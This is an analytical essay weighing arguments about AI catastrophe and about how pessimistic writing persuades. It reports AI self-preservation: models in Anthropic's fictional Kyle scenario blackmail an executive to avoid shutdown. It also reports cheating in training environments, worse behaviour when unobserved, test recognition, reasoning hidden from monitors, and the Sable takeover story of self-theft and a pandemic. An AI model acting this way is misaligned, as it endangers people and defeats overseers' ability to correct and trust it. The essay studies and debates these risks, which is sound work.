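Amodei's main evidence is Anthropic's research on personas, the characters a model can take on. He says a language model absorbs a wide range of humanlike motives from the human writing it first learns from. Later training seems to select among these characters more than it gives the model a new goal. It can also teach the model how to go about a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from its goal.

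One of Anthropic's experiments fits this picture well. Researchers told Claude not to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and in Amodei's account it decided that it must be a "bad person" and began to behave destructively in other ways. When the researchers instead asked Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the environments, the wider bad behavior went away. An AI that cared only about its score would have had little reason to change its behavior elsewhere because researchers reworded an instruction. The underlying theory is that the mechanisms driving Claude first arose as ways to simulate characters. Still, Amodei describes this as a hypothesis that Anthropic is working out how to test.

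None of this leads Amodei to conclude that people are safe. He accepts a more modest pessimistic argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Training is unpredictable and gives AI systems many strange behaviors that nobody intended.
2. Some of these behaviors will be coherent and persistent, especially as systems take on longer tasks.
3. Some will be destructive.
4. Tests before release may fail to reveal them.
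5. More capable systems can do more damage, perhaps eventually enough to threaten everyone.
6. Catastrophe is therefore a real risk, though not a certain or even a probable one on these grounds alone.

An AI could become dangerous without first working out that power is useful. For instance, it might have read many stories about rebellious machines and act one out. It might decide that people deserve extinction for how they treat animals, or that it is playing a video game in which it has to eliminate the other players. It might even seek power because it has a power-hungry personality and enjoys being an evil mastermind more than anything the scheming would achieve.

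This argument also omits two conditions for catastrophe. The same behavior has to be both persistent and destructive, and people have to fail to stop it. A harmless obsession and a brief destructive lapse would together satisfy the second and third premises without endangering humanity. Amodei says the risk has a "measurable probability" but doesn't give a measurement.

### Paperclips, staples and clocks

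Zvi Mowshowitz calls this description of the pessimists a straw man in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a reply in his newsletter. He quotes a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that quotes Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky says the paperclip maximizer wants one thing only because one thing is easier to explain. He says a superintelligence that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred things, would behave no differently in the ways that matter from one that wanted only paperclips.

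Some simple mathematics supports him. Yudkowsky replaces the number of paperclips with a weighted sum, along these lines:

U = 2 × paperclips + 3 × staples + 1,000 × giant mechanical clocks

The AI chooses the plan with the highest expected U. With more steel, energy and factories, it could still carry out every plan it could before, and some new ones. So the highest expected U it can reach can't go down, however many terms the formula has. In Yudkowsky's version each term levels off, so the thousandth clock adds less than the first, but this only makes the gains from extra resources smaller.

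The reasoning does assume that getting the resources destroys nothing else the formula counts. Suppose the formula also includes human lives, and that seizing the world's factories would add a million points' worth of clocks but kill all eight billion people. If each life counts for 0.0001 points, the deaths subtract 800,000 points and the AI still comes out ahead. If each life counts for one point, they subtract eight billion and the AI leaves people alone. As with the off switch, the outcome depends on how the AI ranks its goals, and the number of goals makes no difference by itself. Mowshowitz includes this condition when he says that power is useful for any goal "it does not directly contradict".

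The evidence about personas therefore bears on a different premise from the one Amodei applied it to. A model that absorbs a wide range of human motives may absorb some concern for people, and this could outweigh whatever it would gain from a takeover. But that concern might not be enough, because an AI that badly wanted to cure diseases might seize laboratories to do it. To be safe, it would also have to object to taking power without permission.

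Without the single goal, the pessimists' argument looks like this:

1. Sufficiently capable AI systems will choose their actions by the long-run consequences.
2. Their goals, whether one or a hundred, will give too little weight to human survival and consent.
3. More power would help them achieve almost any goals of that kind.
4. They will be able to take power even if people resist.
5. They will therefore take it, and humanity will die out or permanently lose control of its future.

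This version needs only one of the two assumptions that Amodei attributed to the pessimists. The AI must pursue its goals in what he calls a "clean, consequentialist manner", meaning that it picks actions purely for their expected results, but it doesn't need a single narrow goal. Yudkowsky's point about staples doesn't avoid this assumption, since an AI that adds up expected staples and clocks is already choosing by results. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, a reference entry that Yudkowsky helped edit, gives as its "core premise" that once the machine has evaluated the consequences of two actions, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

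The misunderstanding is understandable, because most people know only the simplified paperclip example and naturally take its simplifications for premises. People have misread the example before. Many took it as a warning about careless instructions, but Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an AI whose makers gave it some other goal, and whose training left it wanting something that looks arbitrary to people. In a forum discussion called *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, one reader was puzzled that he had let almost everyone misinterpret a popular metaphor for a decade before correcting them.

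Amodei could have avoided some of the trouble by saying whom he was answering. He names Yann LeCun as holding the reassuring view he rejects, but he names nobody when he sets out the pessimistic view. Harlan Stewart, who also works at the institute, complains that this lets Amodei deny having misrepresented any particular critic. Readers also have no text to check his account against.

### An incentive is not yet a motive

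Mowshowitz defends the remaining premise in two ways. He first denies that the argument needs it. He says an AI guided by virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do, would conclude that it is good to grow more powerful. He thinks an AI that followed strict moral rules would conclude the same, within the limits of those rules, unless its designers had made it rather dumb. This is hard to accept, because many moral traditions treat grasping for power as a vice, and "don't take control of anything without permission" is not an especially stupid rule. A clever AI might find ways around that rule, but if it went looking for them, it would already care more about results than about its rules.

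His other defense is that the humanlike complexity of today's models won't last. Treating a model as a character is a good way to understand it while it has many limitations, but he expects a sufficiently advanced AI to "get over it" and in effect act optimally. He says the same thing happens to people who become very good at something.

One of Amodei's defenders on the forum LessWrong drew nearly the opposite lesson from human expertise. In most established fields, the defender argued, novices reason laboriously from goals to means, while experts have trained until they see the right move immediately. An AI that writes software might resemble the experts. A consequentialist programmer would ask which actions make the software most likely to get written, and would notice that taking over the world is one of them. A programmer trained to do the things that produce good code could follow the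 same argument, find no flaw in it, and go back to writing code, because having an incentive to seek power would not give it a motive to do so.

The defender admitted that people do both kinds of thinking, since nobody could have reached the Moon by habit. People also weigh consequences to some extent when they act from skilled habit. But an AI can plan far ahead inside a task without applying the same reasoning to the whole world. A chess program searches millions of positions, but its search covers only moves in the game, not actions like bribing its opponent. The pessimists' first premise requires planning that isn't confined to a task.

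A critic in the same discussion answered that it hardly matters how any particular AI thinks. The critic argued that reasoning from consequences works so well that an AI without it won't be powerful enough for what people most want done. If one company built a powerful AI with no tendency to seek power, another could build a stronger one that had it, probably with less effort. The critic thought the best evidence comes from cutthroat competition, with extreme outcomes and no artificial limits, rather than from ordinary life, where people muddle through.

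The claim about power is most plausible for open-ended struggles such as wars or takeover battles between companies. It is less plausible for programming, where Amodei reports that some of the strongest engineers he knows already hand over almost all their coding to AI. The claim about competitors is more worrying, but it changes the argument. The danger would come from people who recklessly build a certain kind of machine, regardless of what training does to an AI when developers are careful. The argument would also require that everyone else, with the help of their own AIs, couldn't contain that machine. Amodei isn't confident that they could, because companies train their models in similar ways and the supposedly good AIs might fail at the same time as the bad ones.

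Yudkowsky's own case for the premise is mainly about plans rather than how a machine thinks. If killing its programmers would let a machine make more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and any sufficiently strong search for ways to make paperclips will find it. The standard objection is that developers train systems that come up with plans, rather than picking plans at random from everything that would work, and the training affects which plans a system considers. Pessimists can reply that ruthless plans often succeed, which affects which systems do well in training. That is a good reply if the training rewards only success. If it also rewards acceptable conduct, the outcome depends on whether that conduct carries over to situations the training didn't cover.

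### How far does trained character carry?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, used fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In one scenario, a model with access to company email learns that an executive named Kyle is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned much as the classic argument predicts. One wrote that its primary goal was to serve American interests, that it could not do so if it were decommissioned, and that it should therefore use the affair as leverage. So a system with a humanlike character can still conclude from its goal that it needs to survive.

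Kutasov and colleagues doubt that a stable goal caused this. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, almost all its safety training consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. They think the model, in an unfamiliar setting, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs tend to do in such stories. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often in a sabotage scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. A fixed drive to survive or to finish a task shouldn't depend on the AI's name.

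They then tried several ways to train the behavior out of Sonnet 4 and measured how often it still occurred in three scenarios that encouraged it.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| The same kind of examples, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
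| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

The advice conversations contained about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of temptation examples. They also resembled the test much less, because the person faced the dilemma and the AI only talked about it. The model trained on them also did best on a broader audit of bad behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios close to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

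In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The model's blackmail rate dropped from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefits of this kind of training persisted through further trial-and-error training aimed at making the model harmless.

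After the advice training, a model in the Kyle scenario considered blackmail and rejected it. It wrote that having a goal "doesn't justify any means to achieve it", and that an AI willing to blackmail its operators should be shut down. Like the shaped programmer, the model recognized the incentive but didn't act on it.

However, a model's stated reasons may not be what drives it. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the scenario, so the models couldn't have read about it, but they might still have suspected a test. Kutasov and colleagues also don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. That matters because pessimists most expect consequentialist habits to form in environments that reward only success.

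Models that behave well in training can also differ in their underlying values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about a specification of how they should behave, then gave them the usual alignment training. Two models with the same alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification they had read about. Developers can use this to steer a model, but a pessimist will notice that the demonstrations of good behavior didn't determine the values by themselves.

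In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic about alignment training in general. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results from May, which showed that some methods generalize much better than others and that the most obvious method generalizes badly. But it means Amodei was too hopeful in January, when he wrote that character-level training was turning out to generalize well.

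Poor generalization is still not evidence that capable AIs will choose everything by its long-run consequences. A model that loses its trained character in a strange situation might behave like a movie villain or just act erratically, as the modest pessimistic argument predicts. The classic argument requires models to converge on long-run planning as they become more capable, whatever character they started with, and none of these experiments tested that.

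The cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 fit neither side's view well. Anthropic blamed them partly on its own security failures and partly on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions "in pursuit of a narrow task". The models were therefore more single-minded while working on the task than Amodei's essay would suggest. But the testers had set the task, and Anthropic didn't report that the models were pursuing any larger goal.

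People who agree about current models can still disagree about what comes next. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document he wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger says he considers most current models pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would want after ideal reflection, he would find it a close call but probably pick Claude. He is still very worried about alignment in the future.

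A more direct test would give a series of increasingly capable models unrelated long tasks in which extra access or money would help but hadn't been offered. If the stronger models took these more often, despite the same training in good conduct, the pessimists' premise would be more plausible. Researchers would also need to know why a model held back, since it might never have considered taking more, or might have decided that it would get caught. Reading the model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to find out. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which is one reason the team now puts more effort into monitoring models' internal activity.

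### Proof for a claim and proof for a policy

Stewart's most serious charge is that Amodei reverses the burden of proof. Stewart argues that a company should have to show that its project won't destroy the world, but that Amodei's company asks its critics for definitive proof that it will.

That is harsher than what Amodei wrote. He correctly says the pessimistic argument isn't definitive proof, but he doesn't demand such proof before anyone acts. He says a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to make quite significant sacrifices. He also supports laws that make AI companies disclose their safety practices, partly because the disclosures would show whether the danger is as serious as people feared. He wants stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" before governments do anything drastic, because drastic rules burden people who don't believe in the risk and who might be right.

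The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Someone who says that superintelligence would inevitably kill everyone needs to be nearly certain of every premise, including the one about long-run consequences, and the evidence doesn't support that much confidence. The case that companies shouldn't build it yet requires only a serious chance of disaster and a judgment about what would be lost by waiting. Amodei's criticism weakens the claim of inevitability but has little effect on the case for waiting.

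His essay even contains some of the best reasons not to wait for clearer evidence. He says some of the traps in training may become evident only when it is too late. He reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes tell it was being tested, and that another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal state to make it believe nobody was evaluating it. He also thinks very powerful AI may arrive soon, which, as Stewart points out, leaves little time to learn by trial and error. If tests can miss the problem and there may be only a year or two to run them, the absence of alarming results isn't very reassuring.

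Amodei, however, rejects a halt mainly because he thinks stopping is impossible. He expects other companies to carry on, and authoritarian countries to continue even if all the companies in democracies stopped. If he is right, a halt would fail even if the pessimists proved every premise. But if a halt could work, it might be worth considering on much weaker evidence. His policy may therefore depend more on this belief about politics than on anything about how AIs choose their actions.

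Both sides also have something at stake. Anthropic sells the technology that a halt would stop, and Amodei writes that AI is worth trillions of dollars a year, which makes restraint very hard. A critic on LessWrong wrote that the dangers in his modest argument are conveniently the kind that Anthropic is set up to catch. Mowshowitz adds that the company has cited its preference for narrowly targeted rules to oppose rules that were already narrow, including California's 2024 safety bill. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute campaigns for an international halt, so it benefits if people believe its argument rests on very few assumptions. These interests are a reason to check what each side says about the other, but they don't affect whether capable AIs will plan by long-run consequences.

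Amodei says the rules should be proportionately strong if truly strong evidence of risk emerges, but he sets no threshold there. He could specify now which behavior, in how many models, would persuade him. The pessimists could likewise specify what a very capable AI would have to do, or refrain from doing, before they gave up their first premise.

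## Does vivid pessimistic writing expose assumptions or hide them?

Writing about AI catastrophe can be pessimistic in four ways. The author may give disaster a high probability, be very sure of that probability, describe the disaster in concrete images, or sound alarmed or scornful. Readers often confuse these, but each can occur without the others. For example, a novelist can describe a nuclear war in graphic detail while thinking it unlikely, and an actuary can report a high death rate without sounding alarmed.

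Probability and confidence are easy to confuse. Two people may both put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, one after years of study and the other because she has no idea. A single good paper might change her estimate a lot and barely affect the other person's. This difference shrinks as estimates approach 0% or 100%. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts Yudkowsky telling a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. That leaves a 0.5% chance that the columnist survives for any reason, including that Yudkowsky's argument is wrong. A sympathetic *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds "probably" before "dies" and otherwise agrees, so it still treats the outcome as likely but not certain.

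Writing can also be vivid without being strident. In a family medicine journal, Huntington (2026) notes the book's storytelling and fables but finds the tone "not shrill". The Spectator's *The end is nigh* compares the same fables to Kipling's *Just So Stories* and calls the argument urgent but not well developed.

These features affect hidden assumptions differently. A high probability is a conclusion, so stating it bluntly doesn't hide any assumptions. The more confident the writer is, the better supported every premise has to be. An image can lead readers to accept a premise without noticing it, but it can also make a premise easier to see, because the writer has to choose the details. Tone matters mainly because it affects who responds.

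### A list that starts after the basics

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) consists of 43 numbered claims about why advanced AI would kill everyone. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human abilities in all areas.) The numbering makes it unusually easy to dispute one claim at a time, though he introduces the piece as a poorly organized list of rants.

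Before the list begins, he clearly states two of his background assumptions. The first is that alignment needn't be perfect. He would settle for a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The second is that alignment is possible. He says people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. So critics who accuse him of demanding a guarantee are attacking a premise he rejects.

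But he also says he will assume that readers know what orthogonality and instrumental convergence are "and why they're true", and that anyone who doesn't needs a different introduction. He names these premises, so they aren't strictly hidden, but a newcomer won't learn the reasons for them or how strong a version the list requires, and philosophers mostly dispute the strength of instrumental convergence.

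The list's most memorable image supports the claim that a very intelligent system with an internet connection could overpower humanity without relying on human factories. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that gets someone to make the first parts of a microscopic factory, whose products spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's bodies and kill everyone at once. He offers this as a minimum, because a real superintelligence might think of something better.

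The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who published a list of disagreements with Yudkowsky, pointed out that such stories rely on an unstated assumption that the AI is vastly smarter than it needs to be. The argument should be about the first AI capable of trying to take over. That AI would either be weaker than the one in the story or arrive when people already had aligned AIs almost as capable, and both possibilities are less frightening.

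A mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research had privately written a similar list, and mentioned it only after Christiano published his. In their lists, both accused Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that a particular approach doesn't obviously solve alignment with the claim that nobody can solve it in time. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would keep such a list private. Another reader replied that when a respected figure writes a long, angry post saying that other people's efforts are useless, those people stop proposing ideas. Someone else said that critics of Yudkowsky have to meet a higher standard than his supporters.

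This is only weak evidence that the tone silenced people. The student ranked several reasons, and the first was the amount of work needed to turn the notes into a proper post. The second was the fear that readers would dismiss a newcomer without a reputation, which would apply to a polite post too. Some readers found the bluntness helpful, and one said Yudkowsky's feedback was easier to trust because he so obviously wasn't trying to impress anyone. Still, the student had found real gaps in the argument and might never have mentioned them. If that happens often, an author's premises will look more widely accepted than they are.

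### What Mink illustrates and what it presupposes

Yudkowsky and Soares open many chapters of their 2025 book with parables, which they hope will convey some points more simply. In one series of vignettes, a fictional company called Galvanic trains a chatbot, Mink, to delight its users and keep them talking. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), an AI trained this way might drug people to make them express happiness if it gained more power than it had in training. Or it might develop a stranger preference, as far from human flourishing as the sweetener sucralose is from sugar.

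Mink illustrates the premise that rewarding good behavior doesn't determine the preference behind it. Many preferences could lead a chatbot to please its users during training, and they might lead to very different behavior once the chatbot had more options.

The story also needs several premises that it doesn't illustrate:

- Training gives Mink lasting preferences, and not just a role it plays or a collection of habits.
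- Mink wants as much as it can get, and cares too little about consent to hold back.
- It gains enough power to rearrange people's lives.
- Galvanic doesn't notice the problem in time, or can't fix it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for some of these assumptions elsewhere in the book, so they can fairly take them for granted here. But a reader who remembers Mink may feel that the story has established all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares decide what Mink wants, so the story can show that an outcome makes sense but not how often real training would produce it.

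*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* states the main premise in a couple of sentences, without a story: training may produce a tangle of inhuman drives that happen to earn rewards, and those drives may lead to catastrophe when the AI becomes more powerful or meets unfamiliar situations. The essay presents this concern as serious, but less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares think it is. A direct statement like this is much easier to partly agree with than a parable.

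Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object to the whole method. They founded Mechanize, which aims to automate work with AI and would be harmed if governments halted AI development. They count more than 1,400 words about Mink in the chapter on misalignment, plus an 800-word conversation between two aliens, but "effectively zero empirical research" showing that current training gives AIs alien motives. They say an extended metaphor is hard to answer because its premises are never stated cleanly.

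Barnett and colleagues also say Yudkowsky and Soares's theory can't be tested. In their online material, Yudkowsky and Soares list real cases of AI misbehavior, such as models cheating on coding tasks and flattering users, and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these vices are all distinctly human. If good behavior doesn't count against the theory either, because training would make any chatbot act friendly, they ask what evidence would.

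The complaint about format is fair, but readers can still identify the premises, since Barnett and colleagues state the book's thesis in two sentences and then attack it step by step. Their best point is about a premise that the parables make easy to miss. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar that later led them to make artificial sweeteners. But evolution can shape a brain only through genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly. If that difference matters as much as Barnett and colleagues think, what an AI learns may be much more predictable than the comparison suggests.

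The point about human vices is less damaging. A reader of a forum copy of the essay called alien preferences a red herring, because a selfish human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too. Mink's strangeness makes the story memorable, but the argument requires only an AI that cares too little about people. Another reader objected to the demand for data, arguing that if there are good reasons to expect a behavior only in very capable systems, its absence today does little to refute the prediction. That's true, but someone still has to defend those reasons.

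Barnett and colleagues' own images also have hidden premises. They compare a friendly chatbot to a coworker who brings in homemade cookies, whom nobody would suspect of poisoning the office without specific evidence. But people know from long experience that coworkers rarely poison anyone, and coworkers haven't been through millions of rounds of training to appear generous. To show that an agent can have some power without being able to conquer the world, they point to Microsoft, which is hard to control but can't wipe out humanity. But Microsoft relies on human employees, who would refuse to help it wipe out humanity.

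The charge that arguments for existential risk are unfalsifiable can also rest on an unstated premise. For example, when Koçak and colleagues used language models to analyze Marc Andreessen's argument, the models labeled as implicit the factual claim that these arguments are untestable, the premise pessimists would dispute.

### The authors' answer, and a longer story

*Are you just pessimistic?*, on the book's website, is Yudkowsky and Soares's general answer to complaints about their stories. It says that what matters is "the arguments, not the dire-sounding stories". They imagine someone predicting that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. People could write hundreds of stories in which this comes true and hundreds in which it doesn't, but counting them wouldn't show how likely it is. The prediction is implausible because it's so specific and nobody powerful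 is trying to make it happen. They say that a superintelligence leading to a good future for humans is implausible for the same reasons.

They then state their argument without fiction. Researchers are trying to build AIs far smarter than people and will probably succeed. Current methods give people very little ability to choose where those AIs will steer the future, and most of the many possible directions are bad.

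This version is much easier to examine. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review, also calls the online resources more coherent than the book. The plain version shows, for instance, that the argument depends on what "most" means. Training isn't a random draw from all possible goals, and developers are trying hard to produce a good result, while nobody is trying to produce purple whales. Many different futures would also be good, whereas "exactly eight purple whales" describes a very narrow range of outcomes. The comparison works only if developers' efforts have little effect, which is the argument's third and most disputed sentence. The plain version also leaves out the claim that people couldn't stop an AI that steered toward a bad outcome.

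Even a formal restatement involves choices. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) restates the book's thesis as the claim that building superintelligence with current techniques would cause a catastrophe for civilization, then divides that claim into four parts that must all be true. The first is that current techniques can produce superintelligence. But the claim is about what would happen *if* someone built it, so it doesn't depend on that part, which matters only for how worried to be.

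The book's longest story takes up three chapters and follows an AI called Sable. Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biology laboratories, starts a pandemic, and eventually becomes a superintelligence that takes over the Earth. Because the story has institutions and a sequence of events, critics can check it in a way they can't check a parable. Kraus finds several points where Sable could have failed. Its makers ignore that it has begun thinking in a language they can't interpret. Better security might have stopped the theft, and stricter laboratories might have prevented the plague.

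Kraus also notes that society doesn't change while the AI advances. When the story begins, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and there is no meaningful regulation. Intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus called these assumptions unrealistic in 2025, and even less plausible for a future in which AI has Sable's abilities. Developers have taken some precautions since then. In 2026, for instance, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its models and let METR review its safety claims. Such precautions might not stop something like Sable, though, since METR's reviewers doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

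So what the details describe matters more than how many there are. At each step of Sable's story, a critic can ask what could have prevented the disaster. Mink's bizarre preferences are vivid, but they don't help answer that question.

### Candor and backlash

On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares also defend talking bluntly about extinction. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, they reject the advice to talk instead about job losses, bioterrorism or data centers' water use. They say that people are good at spotting insincerity and that frank conversations go better. They also argue that measures against deepfakes won't stop a superintelligence, and that there may be no time to lead people gently from one issue to the next. They say friends of theirs spent years raising milder concerns with politicians and achieved nothing that would prevent superintelligence.

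Their evidence that frankness works is mostly Soares's own experience. At one dinner, after other guests had raised the risk of terrorists using AI, an elected official said he was more afraid of self-improving AIs that might wipe everyone out, possibly within three years. Officials who agree to have dinner with Soares are probably more interested in the subject than most, so this doesn't show how a typical politician would react.

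The argument from honesty doesn't depend on such results. It implies that softened language can hide the assumption that matters most. Suppose someone wants strict limits on AI chips because they expect extinction, but publicly cites water use. Listeners will look for a premise that connects water to those limits and won't find a good one. Yudkowsky and Soares say that arguments tend to look "off" when the people making them consider them secondary.

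Amodei makes the opposite case in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He criticizes "doomerism", by which he means the belief that doom is inevitable and, more generally, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He says some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts. In his account, they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He argues that this made a backlash inevitable, and that in 2025 and 2026 politicians were thinking more about AI's opportunities than its risks, even though the danger was closer.

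Amodei's account is plausible, but he doesn't show that alarming language caused the change. Politicians also had economic reasons to favor AI, and some would have resisted regulation however calmly people asked for it. Amodei also writes vividly himself. He asks readers to imagine a country of geniuses in a datacenter, names a chapter after a line spoken by the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and says he hopes to "jolt people awake".

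| Text | Chance of disaster | Confidence | Images | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI Ruin* | Near certain on the current path | Very high | Microscopic machines that kill everyone at once | Exasperated |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Near certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods | Very high | Mink, Sable and other stories | Urgent |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei) | A real risk, with good odds of avoiding it | Moderate | A country of geniuses | Urgent |
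| *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett and colleagues) | Implausible on current evidence | High | The coworker's cookies, Microsoft | Scornful |

The label "doomerism" lumps together objections to an author's confidence, images, tone and policies, so it is a poor guide to which premise is wrong. It also lets readers dismiss a calm argument for a high probability of doom because other people have argued for it hysterically. Amodei also calls the belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling. That criticism would apply to people who give up, but Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt, and the prediction in their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional.

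In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued about candor with Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute. While helping to choose which AI safety projects to fund, Alexander had asked MIRI what it offered that more polished organizations didn't. MIRI answered "moral clarity", according to his 2025 *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten.

Bensinger complained on X that people in the effective altruism movement had been too strategic about AI. He singled out "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people", meaning Amodei and people around the foundation Open Philanthropy. He said they played down their fears to gain influence. He also said they demanded proof that alignment was intractable but assumed without proof that governments couldn't cooperate. He argued that society makes sense of things only if specialists say what they think, and that engineers normally have to show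 that their work is safe.

Alexander replied that these people had been quite open. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, had publicly put the chance of doom at 50%, and Amodei had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They didn't believe that every strategy except a pause was hopeless, so they didn't say it. Alexander also thought MIRI's style drove people away, and said he often heard from readers who had been put off by MIRI but then took AI risk seriously because of his writing.

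Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, thought both were confused. He said Bensinger had merged people with very different views into one imaginary opponent. He also doubted that MIRI had made Amodei's job harder, because most of Amodei's audience had never heard of the organization and found the danger implausible for their own reasons. Others said Bensinger's description roughly fit Anthropic's leaders. Bensinger apologized for blurring several groups and for "sarcastically embedding" his criticisms in his summaries of their views. Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining other safety advocates.

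Sarcasm did more harm here than bluntness. Bensinger mixed his opponents' views with his own opinion of them, which made it hard to tell which assumptions anyone held. He could have said just as forcefully that particular people were hiding particular beliefs, and readers could have checked those claims. The underlying question is whether cautious public statements hide greater fear or accurately report less of it, and readers can't tell which from tone alone.

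### Is "probability of doom" a useful idea?

In his 2023 notes on existential risk from superintelligence, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen calls "probability of doom" a conceptual hazard, meaning an idea that leads people into mistakes just by being used. What happens depends on people's choices, but he kept hearing employees of AI companies quote the figure fatalistically, as if their own decisions had no effect on it. He thinks the figure is mainly useful as marketing, because a forceful number from a respected person makes others stop and wonder why.

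Commenters on LessWrong replied that people sensibly estimate their chances of winning a war, even though the result depends on their own actions. One gave a 7% chance that anyone would be alive in a hundred years, but 98% if all AI research somehow stopped. Giving both numbers avoids much of Nielsen's problem because it makes the assumption about human choices explicit, but it doesn't show why the first is so low. Another commenter proposed dropping the figure and asking people how soon they expect dangerous AI and how hard they think alignment is.

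Nielsen also explains why pessimists struggle to be concrete. The most convincing case for extinction would describe a detailed route to it, but publishing a workable route would create the danger. And any route a human can describe in full doesn't require superhuman intelligence. So pessimists stay vague, and critics dismiss them for it. One commenter replied that a good argument needs far less detail than a blueprint. Sable's story supports this, since Kraus could criticize its assumptions about security and government without instructions for making a plague. But if a critic says no technology could do what the story requires, the author may be unable to answer safely.

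### When details make a story seem more likely

Adding detail to a prediction can only make it less probable, because there are more ways for it to be wrong. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how easily people forget this. They described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

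Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. At a 1982 conference, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people, most of them analysts, to forecast events for the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviets would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. The invasion made a break in relations easier to believe by supplying a cause.

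A story like Sable's could have the same effect. It can't be more probable than the general claim that some AI takes over, but it may be more convincing. Optimistic stories can mislead in the same way, for instance by describing how a friendly AI discovers a dangerous one and helps engineers shut it down.

How often people commit the fallacy depends on how the question is worded. Some psychologists, notably Gerd Gigerenzer, argue that some participants in the Linda experiment took "probable" to mean something like "plausible". In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65% of people gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the question asked *how many* of 100 men fit each description, only 25% made the mistake. A reader of an AI scenario could likewise imagine 100 possible futures in which someone builds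 superintelligence, and ask how many include an AI takeover and how many include a takeover that starts with a pandemic. This won't reveal the right numbers, but it makes it obvious that the second number can't be larger than the first.

A detailed story can also raise someone's estimate for a good reason, by revealing a route they hadn't considered. This is hard to distinguish from the effect of vividness, because imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely even without new information. In a study by John Carroll, published in 1978, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 US presidential election thought he was more likely to win, while those who had imagined Gerald Ford winning thought Ford was, though neither group had learned anything new about the candidates. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter reported in 1982 that imagining could affect behavior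 too. About 47% of householders who had imagined themselves enjoying cable television later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who had only heard about its benefits.

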